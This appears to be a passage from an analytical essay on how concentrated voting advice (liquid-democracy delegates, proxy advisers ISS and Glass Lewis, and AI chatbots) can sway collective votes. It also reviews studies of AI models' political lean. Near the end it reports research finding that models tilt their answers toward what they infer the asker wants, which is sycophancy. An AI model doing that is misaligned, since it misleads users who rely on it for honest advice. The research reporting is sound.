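Kahng and colleagues also proved that no delegation rule can fix this if each member decides based only on the people they know. Any such rule that sometimes beats direct voting by a lasting margin will do substantially worse than direct voting in some large groups. Capping the number of votes one delegate can hold avoids the problem, but someone must then coordinate the delegations. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) suggests that members name several acceptable delegates, so that the system can spread votes among them. If the delegates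 are AI assistants, this would help only if they ran on models that make different errors.

*Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) argues that these results depend on unrealistic patterns of delegation. In its model, votes become less concentrated, and delegation can help without doing serious harm. The disagreement is mostly about how concentrated delegation becomes in practice. Members of a party know different people, which tends to spread votes out, but a handful of companies supply most AI assistants, so the concentrated case is more realistic for AI.

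The German Pirate Party provides the most detailed record of delegation among people. It ran its online votes on LiquidFeedback, where one linguistics professor collected so many delegations that Der Spiegel described his vote as "like a decree". In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) analysed almost 500,000 votes on 6,517 proposals between 2010 and 2013. Most members received no delegations, while a few received many. Without the delegations, 84.9% of the results would have been the same. The most powerful members usually voted with the majority, and reversed results only about a third as often as they could have.

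Kling and colleagues think that social pressure explains much of this restraint, since votes on the platform were public and members could withdraw a delegation at any time. Little of that applies to an AI model, whose users can switch to another one but don't see how it advised everyone else or how many votes it supplied. The Pirates' delegates also didn't represent members' views especially closely. Before a delegation, the member and the delegate had agreed on 61% of the proposals both had voted on, compared with 51% for two members picked at random. People evidently delegate their votes without checking closely whether the recipient shares their views.

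Coin-flip calculations can also err in the other direction. In the Pirate data, the Banzhaf index, a widely used measure of voting power that treats voters as independent coin flips, understated how often powerful members could decide a result. Proposals typically needed a two-thirds majority, and members voted in favour about 71% of the time, so results were often close to the threshold. Coin flips would have put them near 50%. The influence of a bloc, or of a developer, depends on how often results fall near the threshold.

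DAOs use liquid democracy with money at stake. *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (2024), by Hall and Miyazaki, who later tested models on Japan's election, covers 18 DAOs with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, holders delegated 17% of the voting tokens, and these were concentrated among the most popular delegates. But Hall, who advises the investment firm a16z's crypto research team, adds in a summary of the study that delegates voted on only 33% of proposals on average. Even the largest delegates usually held a small fraction of all tokens, but their share of the votes cast was much bigger because so many other holders didn't vote. An AI delegate would never forget to vote, so the same number of delegated tokens would give it more influence than they would give a human delegate.

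The website's design affects who receives these tokens. Hall and Miyazaki estimate that online hubs for finding a delegate substantially increase delegation and voting. Hall recommends that the hubs not sort delegates by the number of tokens they already hold, because that sends still more tokens to the largest delegates. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025), a study of five large crypto projects, likewise describes how highly ranked delegates gather influence whether or not they share the community's priorities. The sort order works as a default for holders who have no preference.

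### Which counting rules withstand AI errors

The formula converts a tilt into a shift in votes, but the counting rule determines how that shift affects the outcome. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested this in *Generative AI voting* (2026) with 363 simulated elections. They gave language models profiles of real voters, including their age, politics and priorities, had the models fill in the ballots, and compared the results with people's actual choices. Some of the elections were US presidential contests, and the others were based on a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents distributed points among 33 projects competing for city money.

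The models matched individual voters 84.5% of the time in the two-option US elections but only 5.7% of the time on Aarau's real ballots. A long ballot leaves the model far more to guess, even with a detailed profile of the voter. Some errors were also systematic. Meta's small Llama 3 model kept choosing from the same limited set of projects whichever voter it represented, so its errors would add up instead of cancelling out.

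Majumdar and colleagues then counted the Aarau ballots in different ways. *Greedy* counting, the usual method, funds the most popular project, then the next, until the money runs out. The *method of equal shares* divides the budget equally among voters, and each voter's share can go only to projects they voted for. A project wins if its supporters can jointly pay for it. Phragmén's rule, like equal shares, aims for proportional results. With these two methods, the outcome of the AI ballots agreed with the human outcome by 69.9% on average, measured by comparing projects in pairs. That was 31.6% higher than with greedy counting.

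Part of this advantage comes from the number of winners. Equal shares tends to replace one expensive project with several cheap ones, and two outcomes overlap more easily when there are more winners. When Majumdar and colleagues kept only as many winners as greedy counting produced, the advantage fell to 22.8%. The models were also weak by current standards, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, and newer ones may match voters better under any rule.

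The study tested how well counting rules hold up when a model fails to represent its users, not when it tilts them towards one option. Equal shares is stable because cheap projects need little support to win, so scattered mistakes rarely remove them. But for the same reason, a model that steered many users towards the same cheap project could more easily get it funded. Under equal shares, a model that supplied 10% of the ballots could direct at most about 10% of the budget. With greedy counting, the same ballots could have no effect, or they could decide which of two large projects receives most of the money.

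## What proxy advisers show about concentrated voting advice

The best measurements of how far one source of advice can move many votes come from shareholder votes at company meetings. A *proxy adviser* is a firm that sells investors recommendations on how to vote their shares. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, hold more than 90% of the American market. Each writes voting rules, applies them to thousands of companies and sends the resulting recommendations to more than a thousand clients, much as a developer's default reaches everyone who uses its model. Researchers can see both the recommendations and the votes, so they can estimate the combined effect of usage, open choices, following and tilt without measuring each separately.

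### Why investors buy advice

American companies hold about 250,000 shareholder votes a year, to elect directors, approve executives' pay and decide on proposals from shareholders. Institutional investors, mainly mutual funds and pension funds, cast over 70% of these votes, according to *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice* (Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, 2025). One of them, the fund manager Vanguard, voted on 184,521 items at 13,490 companies in 2022. At 15 minutes per item, that would be a year's work for about 23 people. Vanguard can easily afford them, but a fund a thousandth of its size that holds shares in the same companies would have to vote on the same items and need just as many people.

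The smaller fund would also gain very little from their work. Suppose it owns 0.1% of a company, and the right decision on a proposal is worth $10 million to all shareholders together. The fund would get $10,000 of that. If its vote has a 1% chance of deciding the result, careful research is worth at most $100 to the fund.

A fund in this position might prefer not to vote, but American regulators discouraged that. *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026) traces the pressure to a 1974 pension law, which made voting part of pension managers' duty to the people whose money they manage. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, told fund managers to adopt written policies for voting in their clients' interest and made mutual funds publish their votes. In letters they have since withdrawn, SEC staff also indicated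 that managers could avoid their own conflicts of interest by leaving votes to an outside adviser. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026), a speech by the head of the SEC division that oversees fund managers, concedes that managers may have come to see buying advice as a legal safe harbour.

ISS began selling such advice in 1985 and Glass Lewis in 2003. A report on a company costs about the same to write whether ten or three thousand clients read it, so the firm with the most clients can charge each of them less. ISS now has over 3,000 clients and Glass Lewis about 1,300. The largest public pension funds pay between $50,000 and $500,000 a year, far less than 23 analysts would cost.

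### How many votes a recommendation moves

Estimates of ISS's influence range from 6% of the votes to about half. Much of the research concerns *say-on-pay*, an advisory vote in which shareholders approve or reject what a company pays its top executives. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) covers those votes, while *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (Choi, Fisch and Kahan, 2010) covers elections in which each director runs unopposed. Lux and colleagues also summarise studies by Copland, Larcker and Tayan (2018) and by Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2022).

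| Study | Votes | Loss of support when ISS objects |
|---|---|---|
| Malenko and Shen | Say-on-pay, 2010–2011 | 25 points |
| Choi and colleagues | Unopposed directors, 2005–2006 | 6–10% of votes |
| Copland and colleagues | Say-on-pay, institutional investors | 27.7 points (95.3% against 67.6%) |
| Brav and colleagues | Proposals on which ISS opposed management | 50.7 points among institutions, 1.8 among retail investors |

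Copland and colleagues compared support for pay plans that ISS backed with support for those it opposed, but the difference can overstate ISS's influence. If a company's shares fall by half while its chief executive's pay doubles, ISS will probably object, but many investors would have voted no anyway. Choi and colleagues give other reasons why votes and advice may agree. An investor may have picked an adviser whose views it already shared, or may use facts from the adviser's report to reach its own decision. They would say the adviser caused a vote only if the investor voted that way because of the recommendation itself.

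Malenko and Shen found a way to separate the effect of ISS's recommendations from the effect of the pay plan's quality. In 2010 and 2011, ISS started each review by comparing the company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns with the median for its industry. It examined the pay plan in depth only if the returns fell below that cutoff. Companies just below the cutoff were almost identical to those just above it, and small movements in share prices determined which side they were on. But ISS opposed 25% of the pay plans just below the cutoff and only 10% of those just above it, according to Malenko's summary of *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*. Shareholder support also dropped abruptly just below the cutoff. Since the companies were otherwise alike, ISS's recommendations are the only plausible cause.

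Falling just below the line changed ISS's recommendation for only 15 companies in every 100, so even a large effect on those 15 looks small in the average. If a negative recommendation lowers a company's support by 25 points, average support just below the line should be lower by 15% of 25, or 3.75 points. Researchers measure this fall in average support and divide it by 0.15 to get the 25-point effect.

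This method would fail if companies could push their returns just over the line, or if some other feature of the companies changed there. Malenko and Shen found no sign of either. Executive pay and other company characteristics changed smoothly across the line. Support didn't jump in samples where ISS hadn't applied its rule, or at other lines drawn for comparison. Strictly, the result covers only companies near the median in two years of pay votes. Ordinary regressions gave similar figures for other companies and later years, which makes it more likely that the effect was general, but bad pay plans could account for part of those figures.

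In the formula, when ISS changes its recommendation from yes to no, the support in its answers falls by 100 points. If the vote then moves by 25 points, ISS supplies about a quarter of all votes. In the rent-cap example, the AI model supplied 1% of votes by giving advice and 10% by voting for its users.

Choi and colleagues compared directors whom ISS opposed with directors it supported, allowing for attendance at board meetings, the company's returns, accounting problems and other public facts. For a typical director, an objection from ISS was associated with about 13 percentage points less support. They treat this as an upper limit, since their data couldn't include everything ISS's analysts and investors knew. After further tests, they put the shift at 6–10% of votes.

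Part of the disagreement with Malenko and Shen comes from studying different kinds of votes. Shareholders seem more willing to reject a pay plan than a director. *Staying Alive* (Carter and Carlock, 2026) reports that at large companies in the S&P 500, ISS's objections were associated with a loss of 28 points in pay votes in 2026 but only 12.6 points in unopposed director elections. The two conflicting estimates can therefore both be right, and neither is a good general figure for ISS's influence. For pay votes, the 25-point figure is the better estimate, because the cutoff accounts for unobserved differences between companies better than control variables can. Copland and colleagues found a similar raw gap.

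Brav and colleagues' comparison with retail investors, the ordinary people who own shares directly, is harder to interpret. Few retail investors see ISS's recommendations, and their support fell by only 1.8 points when ISS opposed management. Lux and colleagues treat them as a control group, reasoning that if ISS merely identified bad proposals, retail investors should have noticed some of them too. But retail investors may not study proposals closely enough to spot the bad ones, so we can't tell from their votes how institutions would have voted without ISS. Some of the 50.7 points may come from problems that professional investors would have found themselves.

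An adviser whose recommendations many shareholders follow may still recommend mostly what they would have chosen anyway. Choi and colleagues found no characteristic of a director or company that ISS counted as a fault and shareholders counted as a merit, or the reverse. Both objected to directors who skipped meetings or ignored shareholders' resolutions. Estimating how far an adviser changes results requires knowing how its clients would have voted without its advice, which is much harder to observe than whether they followed it.

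### Who votes automatically with an adviser

Some investors almost never depart from the recommendations. Lux and colleagues report that Paul Rose of Ohio State University found 114 institutional investors, managing a total of $5 trillion, whose votes in 2020 matched ISS or Glass Lewis at least 99.5% of the time. Critics call this *robovoting*. About 95% of ballot items are routine, such as approving an auditor, and nearly everyone agrees on them, which partly explains the high match. But even if these investors disagreed with their adviser only on contested items, they must still have followed it on roughly 90% or more of those items.

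The largest asset managers, by contrast, often vote against ISS's advice. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 meetings. Barbara Novick, a co-founder of BlackRock, published figures showing that ISS backed more than 70% of shareholder proposals in 2016 and 2017, while four of the largest managers backed between 14% and 33%. Novick was defending BlackRock against the charge that it followed ISS, but academic research supports her point. Heath and colleagues (2022) found that when ISS and management disagreed, index funds sided with management 55.5% of the time, and the three largest managers did so even more often.

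This makes economic sense, because the biggest managers can spread the cost of a voting team over trillions of dollars. Malenko and Shen likewise found that ISS had more influence at companies whose institutional owners held small stakes or traded often. Investors follow advice more when they have less reason to check it. Voters in down-ballot races are in a similar position, because each has little chance of deciding the result and little time to study the candidates.

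Shifting a quarter of the votes still changes few outcomes, because few corporate votes are close. Câmara and colleagues found a margin below 5 points in only 2.7% of 489,657 votes from 2003 to 2018. Shareholder proposals are closer, and nearly a quarter of them had margins of 10% or less in the seasons that BlackRock reviewed. On pay votes, companies tend to treat opposition above 20% as a serious warning and change their pay plans, so losing 25 points of support can have consequences even when the plan passes.

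Companies also adapt before anyone votes. Choi and colleagues quote the Delaware judge Leo Strine, who described powerful chief executives travelling to ISS's offices in Maryland "on bended knee" to argue their case. If a board drops a plan because it expects ISS to object, ISS has changed the result without changing how any shareholder voted, so a vote count would not capture its influence.

### Why the advice may be slanted

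Many critics object that ISS advises investors on how to vote at a company and also sells consulting to companies that want better assessments. ISS replies that its research staff work apart from the consultants and that the researchers' pay doesn't depend on consulting sales. Li (2016), whose study Lux and colleagues describe, tested this by looking at what happened when Glass Lewis, which had no such consulting business, began covering a company. ISS became tougher on its likely consulting clients than on other companies. Li attributes this to investors being able to compare the two advisers, which made leniency towards a paying client easier to spot.

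ISS keeps its client list secret, so Li had to treat the 1,000 largest companies as likely clients. Large companies differ from small ones in other ways, so the finding could have another explanation. Still, it suggests that a second adviser can discipline the first even if few clients switch, as long as outsiders can see what both recommend.

Advice can also be slanted without any conflict of interest. In Câmara and colleagues' model, investors care about both financial and social returns but weigh them differently, and an adviser has to choose one set of weights. It earns most by choosing a weighted average of its customers' preferences, in which customers who care most about their voting record count for more. That average can be far from what most customers want.

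An adviser might have three equally important clients, two of which give social returns a weight of 10% while the third gives them 80%, for an average of 33%. If a proposal would cost shareholders one unit of financial return and bring three units of social return, its value at a weight of 10% is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, so two of the three clients should oppose it. The adviser uses the average weight, which gives a value of about +0.33, and recommends a yes. If all three clients follow the advice because it is usually good enough, the proposal passes unanimously against the interests of two of them.

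The advisers say that their policies are "an aggregation of institutional investor preferences". Câmara and colleagues accept this but point out that an average can differ from the result of a majority vote. Funds that market themselves as socially responsible have the strongest reason to care about their voting record, so the model predicts that advice will slant toward their preferences. More competition doesn't always help, because a new adviser may attract some clients and lead the old one to move further from the typical investor. The problem disappears only when there are as many advisers as types of customer.

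*Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, 2021) describes another commercial motive. Advisers sell detailed reports, but their recommendations often become public for free. Investors have little reason to buy a report about a vote whose result is certain, so the adviser gains if its recommendations make votes closer. It can do this by opposing the likely winner, usually management, somewhat too often. The reports stay accurate because clients pay for them.

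Simple rules can produce this slant without any false statement. Under one guideline, ISS opposes most directors who sit on more than five public companies' boards. A client who reads the report may see that a particular director has rare experience and undemanding posts elsewhere, and vote in favour. An investor who sees only the recommendation can't tell whether ISS found any problem besides the number of boards. The advisers' defence that they reflect investors' preferences applies here too, because many investors do dislike overcommitted directors and can inspect the guidelines, which ISS publishes every year. Malenko and colleagues don't want to ban recommendations. Without recommendations, many small investors would simply support management, and their votes would contain even less information.

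A third complaint is that advisers apply one house view to questions on which reasonable people differ. In 2024 the medical device company AtriCure asked shareholders to protect its officers from certain lawsuits, as Delaware law had recently allowed. ISS supported the plan. Glass Lewis holds officers to the highest standard of conduct, so it opposed the plan. Some of Glass Lewis's roughly 1,300 clients probably agreed with ISS, but the standard recommendation was the same for all of them. Advisers can reply that clients may set their own voting rules, and ISS applied about 480 custom policies in 2025. But smaller clients without the staff to write a policy are likely to keep the default.

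Outright errors are harder to count. The American Council for Capital Formation, a free-market think tank, found 107 company filings from 2016 to 2018 that disputed advisers' work, alleging 39 factual errors and 51 analytical ones. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents many of the advisers' customers, says most of these were disagreements about method. Companies file these complaints when the advice goes against them, so the filings are a poor guide to how often advisers are wrong.

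Advice may also replace investors' own research. A fund that would have studied a merger itself may buy a cheap recommendation instead. As under liquid democracy, the adviser's mistakes then reach every fund that relies on it. Whether the group loses depends on how much research the advice replaces. Choi and colleagues see ISS largely as a supplier of facts that its clients wouldn't have collected themselves, which is surely right for a fund with $100 at stake. A loss is more likely among medium-sized investors, who could afford some research and might have disagreed with one another.

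### Political pressure and the move to AI

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*, President Trump accused ISS and Glass Lewis of using their power to promote diversity and environmental policies at investors' expense. A German company owns ISS and a Canadian one owns Glass Lewis. Trump directed the SEC to enforce anti-fraud rules against misleading recommendations, to assess whether advisers should register with it, and to consider making them disclose more about their methods and conflicts. The SEC must also analyse whether investors who coordinate their votes through an adviser legally form a group. Trump told the Federal Trade Commission to investigate unfair competition, and the Labor Department to consider making advisers to pension plans fiduciaries, who are legally obliged to act in their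 clients' interest.

Most of these instructions ask agencies to consider a rule, so the order changed little by itself. The Justice Department later withdrew a 1987 letter in which it had told ISS that the company's business raised no antitrust concerns, as Godoy reported for Reuters on 5 August 2026. Jones Day's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry* (2026) counts at least thirteen states that have proposed or enacted rules for advisers, and Florida sued advisers under antitrust law in November 2025. Texas passed a law requiring advisers to disclose when they base a recommendation on non-financial factors, but a court blocked it before trial.

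The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirms that the manager of an index fund may agree with its client not to vote, or only to abstain. Such an agreement would relieve managers of the duty that led them to buy advice, but it could increase a proxy adviser's influence over the remaining votes. If the three largest managers stopped voting at S&P 500 companies, a bloc of other investors that now casts 25% of the votes would cast 33%.

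Some large investors have already moved away from proxy advisers. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm replaced them for American votes with Proxy IQ, its own AI system. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, 2026) explains that Proxy IQ analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. JPMorgan's staff therefore still decide how to vote. The same month, Wells Fargo replaced the proxy adviser ISS with an internal platform that runs on technology from Broadridge, a company that already processes a large share of the world's shareholder votes. Broadridge's newer AI tool extracts and organises the facts about each ballot, reportedly with 95% accuracy before any human check, and leaves the recommendation to the investor.

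Glass Lewis plans to replace its standard recommendations in 2027 with ones tailored to each client's priorities. Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen report in *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* that the firm is also using more AI in its research. It considers fully automated rivals unproven, they report, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

Lux and colleagues expect AI to spread out influence, because it lets an investor apply its own policy to thousands of ballots at low cost. That will happen if investors write detailed policies. If they write short ones, AI models will have to settle the remaining questions, and models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Investors who leave ISS could then vote alike again, without a published guideline that explains why.

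ISS has shown how quickly one firm can change its advice to thousands of investors. It backed 46% of social proposals at S&P 500 companies in both 2023 and 2024, 15% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. Carter and Carlock link the drop to political scrutiny, including Trump's executive order. But most of the drop came in the 2025 season, months before he signed the order, so earlier pressure, weaker proposals or a change in clients' views must explain much of it.

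### Did the advisers lose influence in 2026?

The 2026 season was the first since JPMorgan and Wells Fargo left, and analysts disagree about what it showed. Jones, Vanbastelaer and Grantz (2026), in *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress*, found that the gap in support between pay plans that ISS backed and those it opposed had long been narrowing. Carter and Carlock found that the gap had grown since 2025. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) gives final support figures of 94.4% with ISS's backing and 73.5% without it for the Russell 3000, an index that covers most listed American companies.

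| Source | Companies | Gap in 2026 | Earlier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, mid-season | Russell 3000 | 19.8 points | 27.7 in 2021 |
| Jones and colleagues, mid-season | S&P 500 | 22.6 points | 29.9 in 2021 |
| Cooley, January to June | Russell 3000 | 20.9 points | Not given |
| Carter and Carlock, January to June | S&P 500 | 28 points | 26 in 2025 |

A decline since 2021 is compatible with a small rise in the last year. The last weeks of the season seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two S&P 500 figures for 2026, so the analysts may also have calculated their averages differently. ISS opposed only 8.3% of S&P 500 pay plans, about 40 at most, so a few very unpopular plans can move the average by several points.

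The gap is also a poor measure of influence when ISS changes how often it objects. In 2026 ISS opposed fewer pay plans than the year before. If it stopped objecting to borderline plans, the ones it still opposed were worse on average, and investors would have liked them less whatever ISS recommended, which would widen the gap. For shareholder proposals on corporate governance, the gap instead fell from 35 to 23 points as ISS went from supporting 55% of them to 66%. Both changes in the gap could have occurred without any investor becoming more or less inclined to follow ISS.

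Evidence from Jones and colleagues avoids part of this problem. ISS has opposed many more plans for paying employees in shares over the past few years, yet the voting results have barely changed, so investors evidently didn't follow each new objection. Jones and colleagues attribute the longer decline to large managers, which have built their own voting teams and in some cases let clients choose how to vote. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Tonello, 2026) also describes voting influence as more fragmented. The advisers have probably lost some influence since 2021, but a 20-point gap suggests that they still matter a good deal. No study has yet repeated Malenko and Shen's causal test on recent votes.

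### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

AI developers don't yet have comparable influence over public elections. At most about 10% of American adults sought or planned to seek a recommendation from AI before the 2026 midterms. Even if all of them had voted as AI recommended, all developers together would have influenced about a tenth of the votes, compared with a quarter for ISS alone in Malenko and Shen's sample. ISS has that much influence because its clients face thousands of ballots and must justify how they vote, whereas a citizen faces one ballot every year or two and already has a party preference for the most important races.

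The advisers' clients are also professionals who pay for advice. A pension fund that spends $200,000 a year can ask ISS to explain a recommendation, order a custom policy or threaten to leave. A person using a free chatbot can rewrite a question or switch to another product, but can't negotiate over the model's defaults. Yet investors with trained staff and legal duties still robovoted, accepting nearly every recommendation, so there is little reason to expect busy voters to check an assistant's advice more carefully once they rely on it.

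A bias of the same size would be much harder to detect in a chatbot than in a proxy adviser. ISS and Glass Lewis publish guidelines, their recommendations on contested votes often become public, and mutual funds must disclose their votes. This information allowed Malenko and Shen to find ISS's cutoff and measure its effect, and investors could use it to notice when ISS was easier on a company than Glass Lewis. An AI developer may publish general rules for its model, but the answers appear in private conversations and can differ from one user to the next. Because ballots are secret, nobody can match the answers a person received to that person's vote.

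Chatbots also seldom give an outright recommendation, at least in the Princeton audit of ChatGPT. They are closer to what Choi and colleagues call an information agent, which affects votes by selecting the facts that people see. Researchers can count ISS's recommendations because each is a yes or no, but to find an equivalent slant in a chatbot, they would have to judge the emphasis of thousands of its comparisons.

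Fiduciary duty is another difference between the two cases. A fund manager who votes clients' shares must act in their best interest and take reasonable steps to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The SEC also expects a manager who hires a proxy adviser to review how the adviser handles conflicts of interest. The adviser owes no such duty to the shareholders of the companies it assesses, which is one reason its critics want more regulation, but the fund manager still has a legal duty to question the advice. A citizen who copies a chatbot's answer doesn't have to explain her choice to anyone, and no regulator will ask whether she checked the answer.

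## Which way current models lean when asked for their own view

Unlike proxy advisers, AI developers publish no guidelines on how their models would answer ballot questions, so researchers have to test the models themselves. They ask a model political questions, usually without telling it anything about the person asking, and compare its answers with the positions of parties or groups of voters. A model's "own view" here means the answer it gives in that situation, whether or not the model has anything like a conviction.

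A model's tilt depends on both its lean, measured this way, and what its users would have chosen themselves. A model that answers like the average Democrat has no tilt among average Democrats but a large one among Republicans. The lean is still a useful clue to which way a model will push when voters leave a choice open.

### How researchers measure a lean

| Method | What the model does | What it can show about a default | What it can miss |
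|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Agrees or disagrees with fixed statements | Its answers on broad principles | Its answers on a specific law with costs |
| Comparison with survey groups | Answers a pollster's questions | Which group of people it resembles most | Changes in opinion since the survey |
| Role-play | Makes decisions in an unfolding story | How it trades one value against another | Whether the values belong to the model or the character |
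| Ratings by readers | Writes ordinary answers, which people judge | Slant that users notice | Slant that users don't notice |
| Real referendums | Votes yes or no on an official text | Its vote on a concrete proposal | Whether it remembers the result |

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001 with 62 statements. It scores answers from left to right on economics and from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out its unpublished scoring by submitting 372 sets of random answers. Random answers average out at the centre, so a small model that scores near the centre may not be responding to the content. The researchers then tested eight models in 14 languages with many wordings. Most still averaged left and libertarian, but the language, the instructions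 and the answer format all changed the scores considerably.

In an earlier study, published in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared models with Pew's survey respondents and found the leading ones closest to educated, liberal Americans. Rozado's tests of 24 models, published in 2024, also put them left of centre. That same year, Röttger and colleagues showed how much a model's Political Compass score depends on the prompt, which makes the lean hard to measure.

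### Left of centre on questionnaires and in role-play

Newer models lean the same way on these tests. In April 2026, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models from five developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six scored left of centre on the Political Compass and on a Pew quiz. The lean was modest across 1,540 Pew survey questions, with each model's answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57–63% of them. It was much stronger on the 293 questions that divided the parties most, where the share was 75–82%.

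The Political Compass test may understate how far models lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-wing statements in it and only 20 left-wing ones. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads should therefore score further right, yet all six models scored left.

Role-play gives a similar result for most models. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tests eight models on 20 stories with four stages each. In one story, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, and a privacy group asks the model's character to sue. Crime then falls, but the character gets a warning for a minor infraction and is later wrongly flagged and interrogated. At each stage, the model writes what the character thinks and does. Three AI judges score the text on ten traits. The researchers count five as liberal, such as egalitarianism, and five as conservative, such as respect for tradition. The total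 score runs from −100 (furthest right) to +100 (furthest left).

Seven of the eight models leaned left, with average scores between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, slightly right of centre, but its scores varied so much between stories that the difference from zero was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The paper also gives Grok's overall score as −17.8 and −22.7 elsewhere, so its exact position is unclear.

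When the researchers gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, it scored +15.5, so zero isn't really the middle of this scale. Measured from +15.5, seven models lean left by about 9 to 23 points and Grok leans right by about 23. The scale also counts "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal and "moral certainty" as conservative, so a model gets left-wing points for weighing both sides, which is how developers train assistants to answer. In the paper's trait averages, those two traits account for about a quarter of Claude's leftward score and over 40% of Grok's rightward one. The seven models probably lean left, but less than their scores suggest, and part of their distance from Grok is a difference in tone.

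A model's average score is also a poor guide to its view on any one measure, so finding out how it would advise on a rent cap requires asking it about rent caps specifically. Claude scored well left of centre but opposed a $25 minimum wage and a halfway house in the neighbourhood, both of which GPT supported. All eight models would have let speakers with extreme views give a talk, and none supported teaching gender theory to elementary school pupils.

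### How models voted on real referendums

Swiss voters decide several national questions a year, so researchers can compare a model's principles with its votes on those questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) first compared how 66 models and 184 members of the Swiss parliament answered the Smartvote questionnaire. Smartvote is a *voting advice application*, a website that uses a published method to match a voter's answers on issues to party positions. All 66 models fell in a narrow region left of the parliament's centre. They tended to agree most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

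Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to reply only yes or no. Gemini refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test, which left eight models. On the questionnaire, these eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre party, but on the referendums they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Most of them sided most often with the Centre party or the centre-right Liberals. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

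Grok rejected 45 of the 48 proposals (94%) and Mistral's model rejected 40 (83%). Their votes had little to do with left and right. Grok, for example, rejected 91% of the proposals on which yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those on which it was the conservative one.

A lean against change could affect results more than a lean to the left. If half of a model's users would have approved a typical measure and the model votes no on 94% of measures, its average tilt is 44 points against change, more than twice the tilt in the worked example for the rent cap. With the same usage and open shares as in that example, the yes side would lose an average of 0.44 points if the model only advised and 4.4 points if it voted for its users. Eight of the 48 real referendums had margins under 3 points. But Barmettler forced a one-word answer, and a person chatting with Grok would normally get an explanation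 and could argue with it. Grok's approval rate also rose from 6% to 25% when it was given the full official booklet, including the arguments for and against.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that Smartvote asks mostly about principles, while a referendum concerns a particular law with particular costs. A model that becomes more cautious about approving specific laws will reject more proposals. Because left-wing parties in Switzerland more often recommend voting for change, the model will then agree with them less, even if it hasn't moved to the right. The two tests also used different answer scales, which accounts for some of the fall in agreement but doesn't easily explain why the order of the parties changed.

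A more serious problem is that GPT-5.4, whose votes matched 47 of the 48 results, had probably read about many of them in training. Barmettler found no significant drop in matches for referendums held after a model's release, but the two models with the clearest figures had only eight such votes each, and both matched the result somewhat less often on them. Remembering results might also make a model side with centrist parties, because those parties are usually on the winning side in Switzerland, though Barmettler argues that it wouldn't. Memory can't explain Grok's votes, which went against the actual result 40% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that a left-leaning questionnaire score doesn't carry over to every ballot, and weaker evidence that the models are centrist.

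The answers also depended on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral's model did so on half. Llama, Meta's model, gave answers that favored 94% of proposals in Italian and 54% in French. Such a model would push Italian and French speakers differently on the same ballot, and testing it in only one language would not reveal the difference.

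### How answers change with the asker's politics

Most of these tests gave the model no information about the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the 500 Pew questions on which the parties differed most, adding only one sentence about the asker.

| What the asker said | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "I'm an AI audit researcher from a university" | Within 5 points of the figure for "nothing" |
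| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

All six models moved from the Democratic side to the Republican side when the asker was a conservative. The researchers' main measure compares the models' answers with those of each party's supporters. On that measure, the models shifted about eight times as far towards a conservative asker as towards a progressive one, partly because models already close to Democrats have little room to move further left.

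Törnberg and Schimmel think the models also assume by default that the asker leans left. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on 30 of the most partisan questions. With no information about the asker, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. When asked to describe the unknown asker, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, a standard test of a model's own views partly measures *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, towards an imagined academic.

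The experiment's wording, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", describes the asker, but a model could also take it as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed to the results. They also warn that a model's account of what the asker wants may not reflect what determined its answer.

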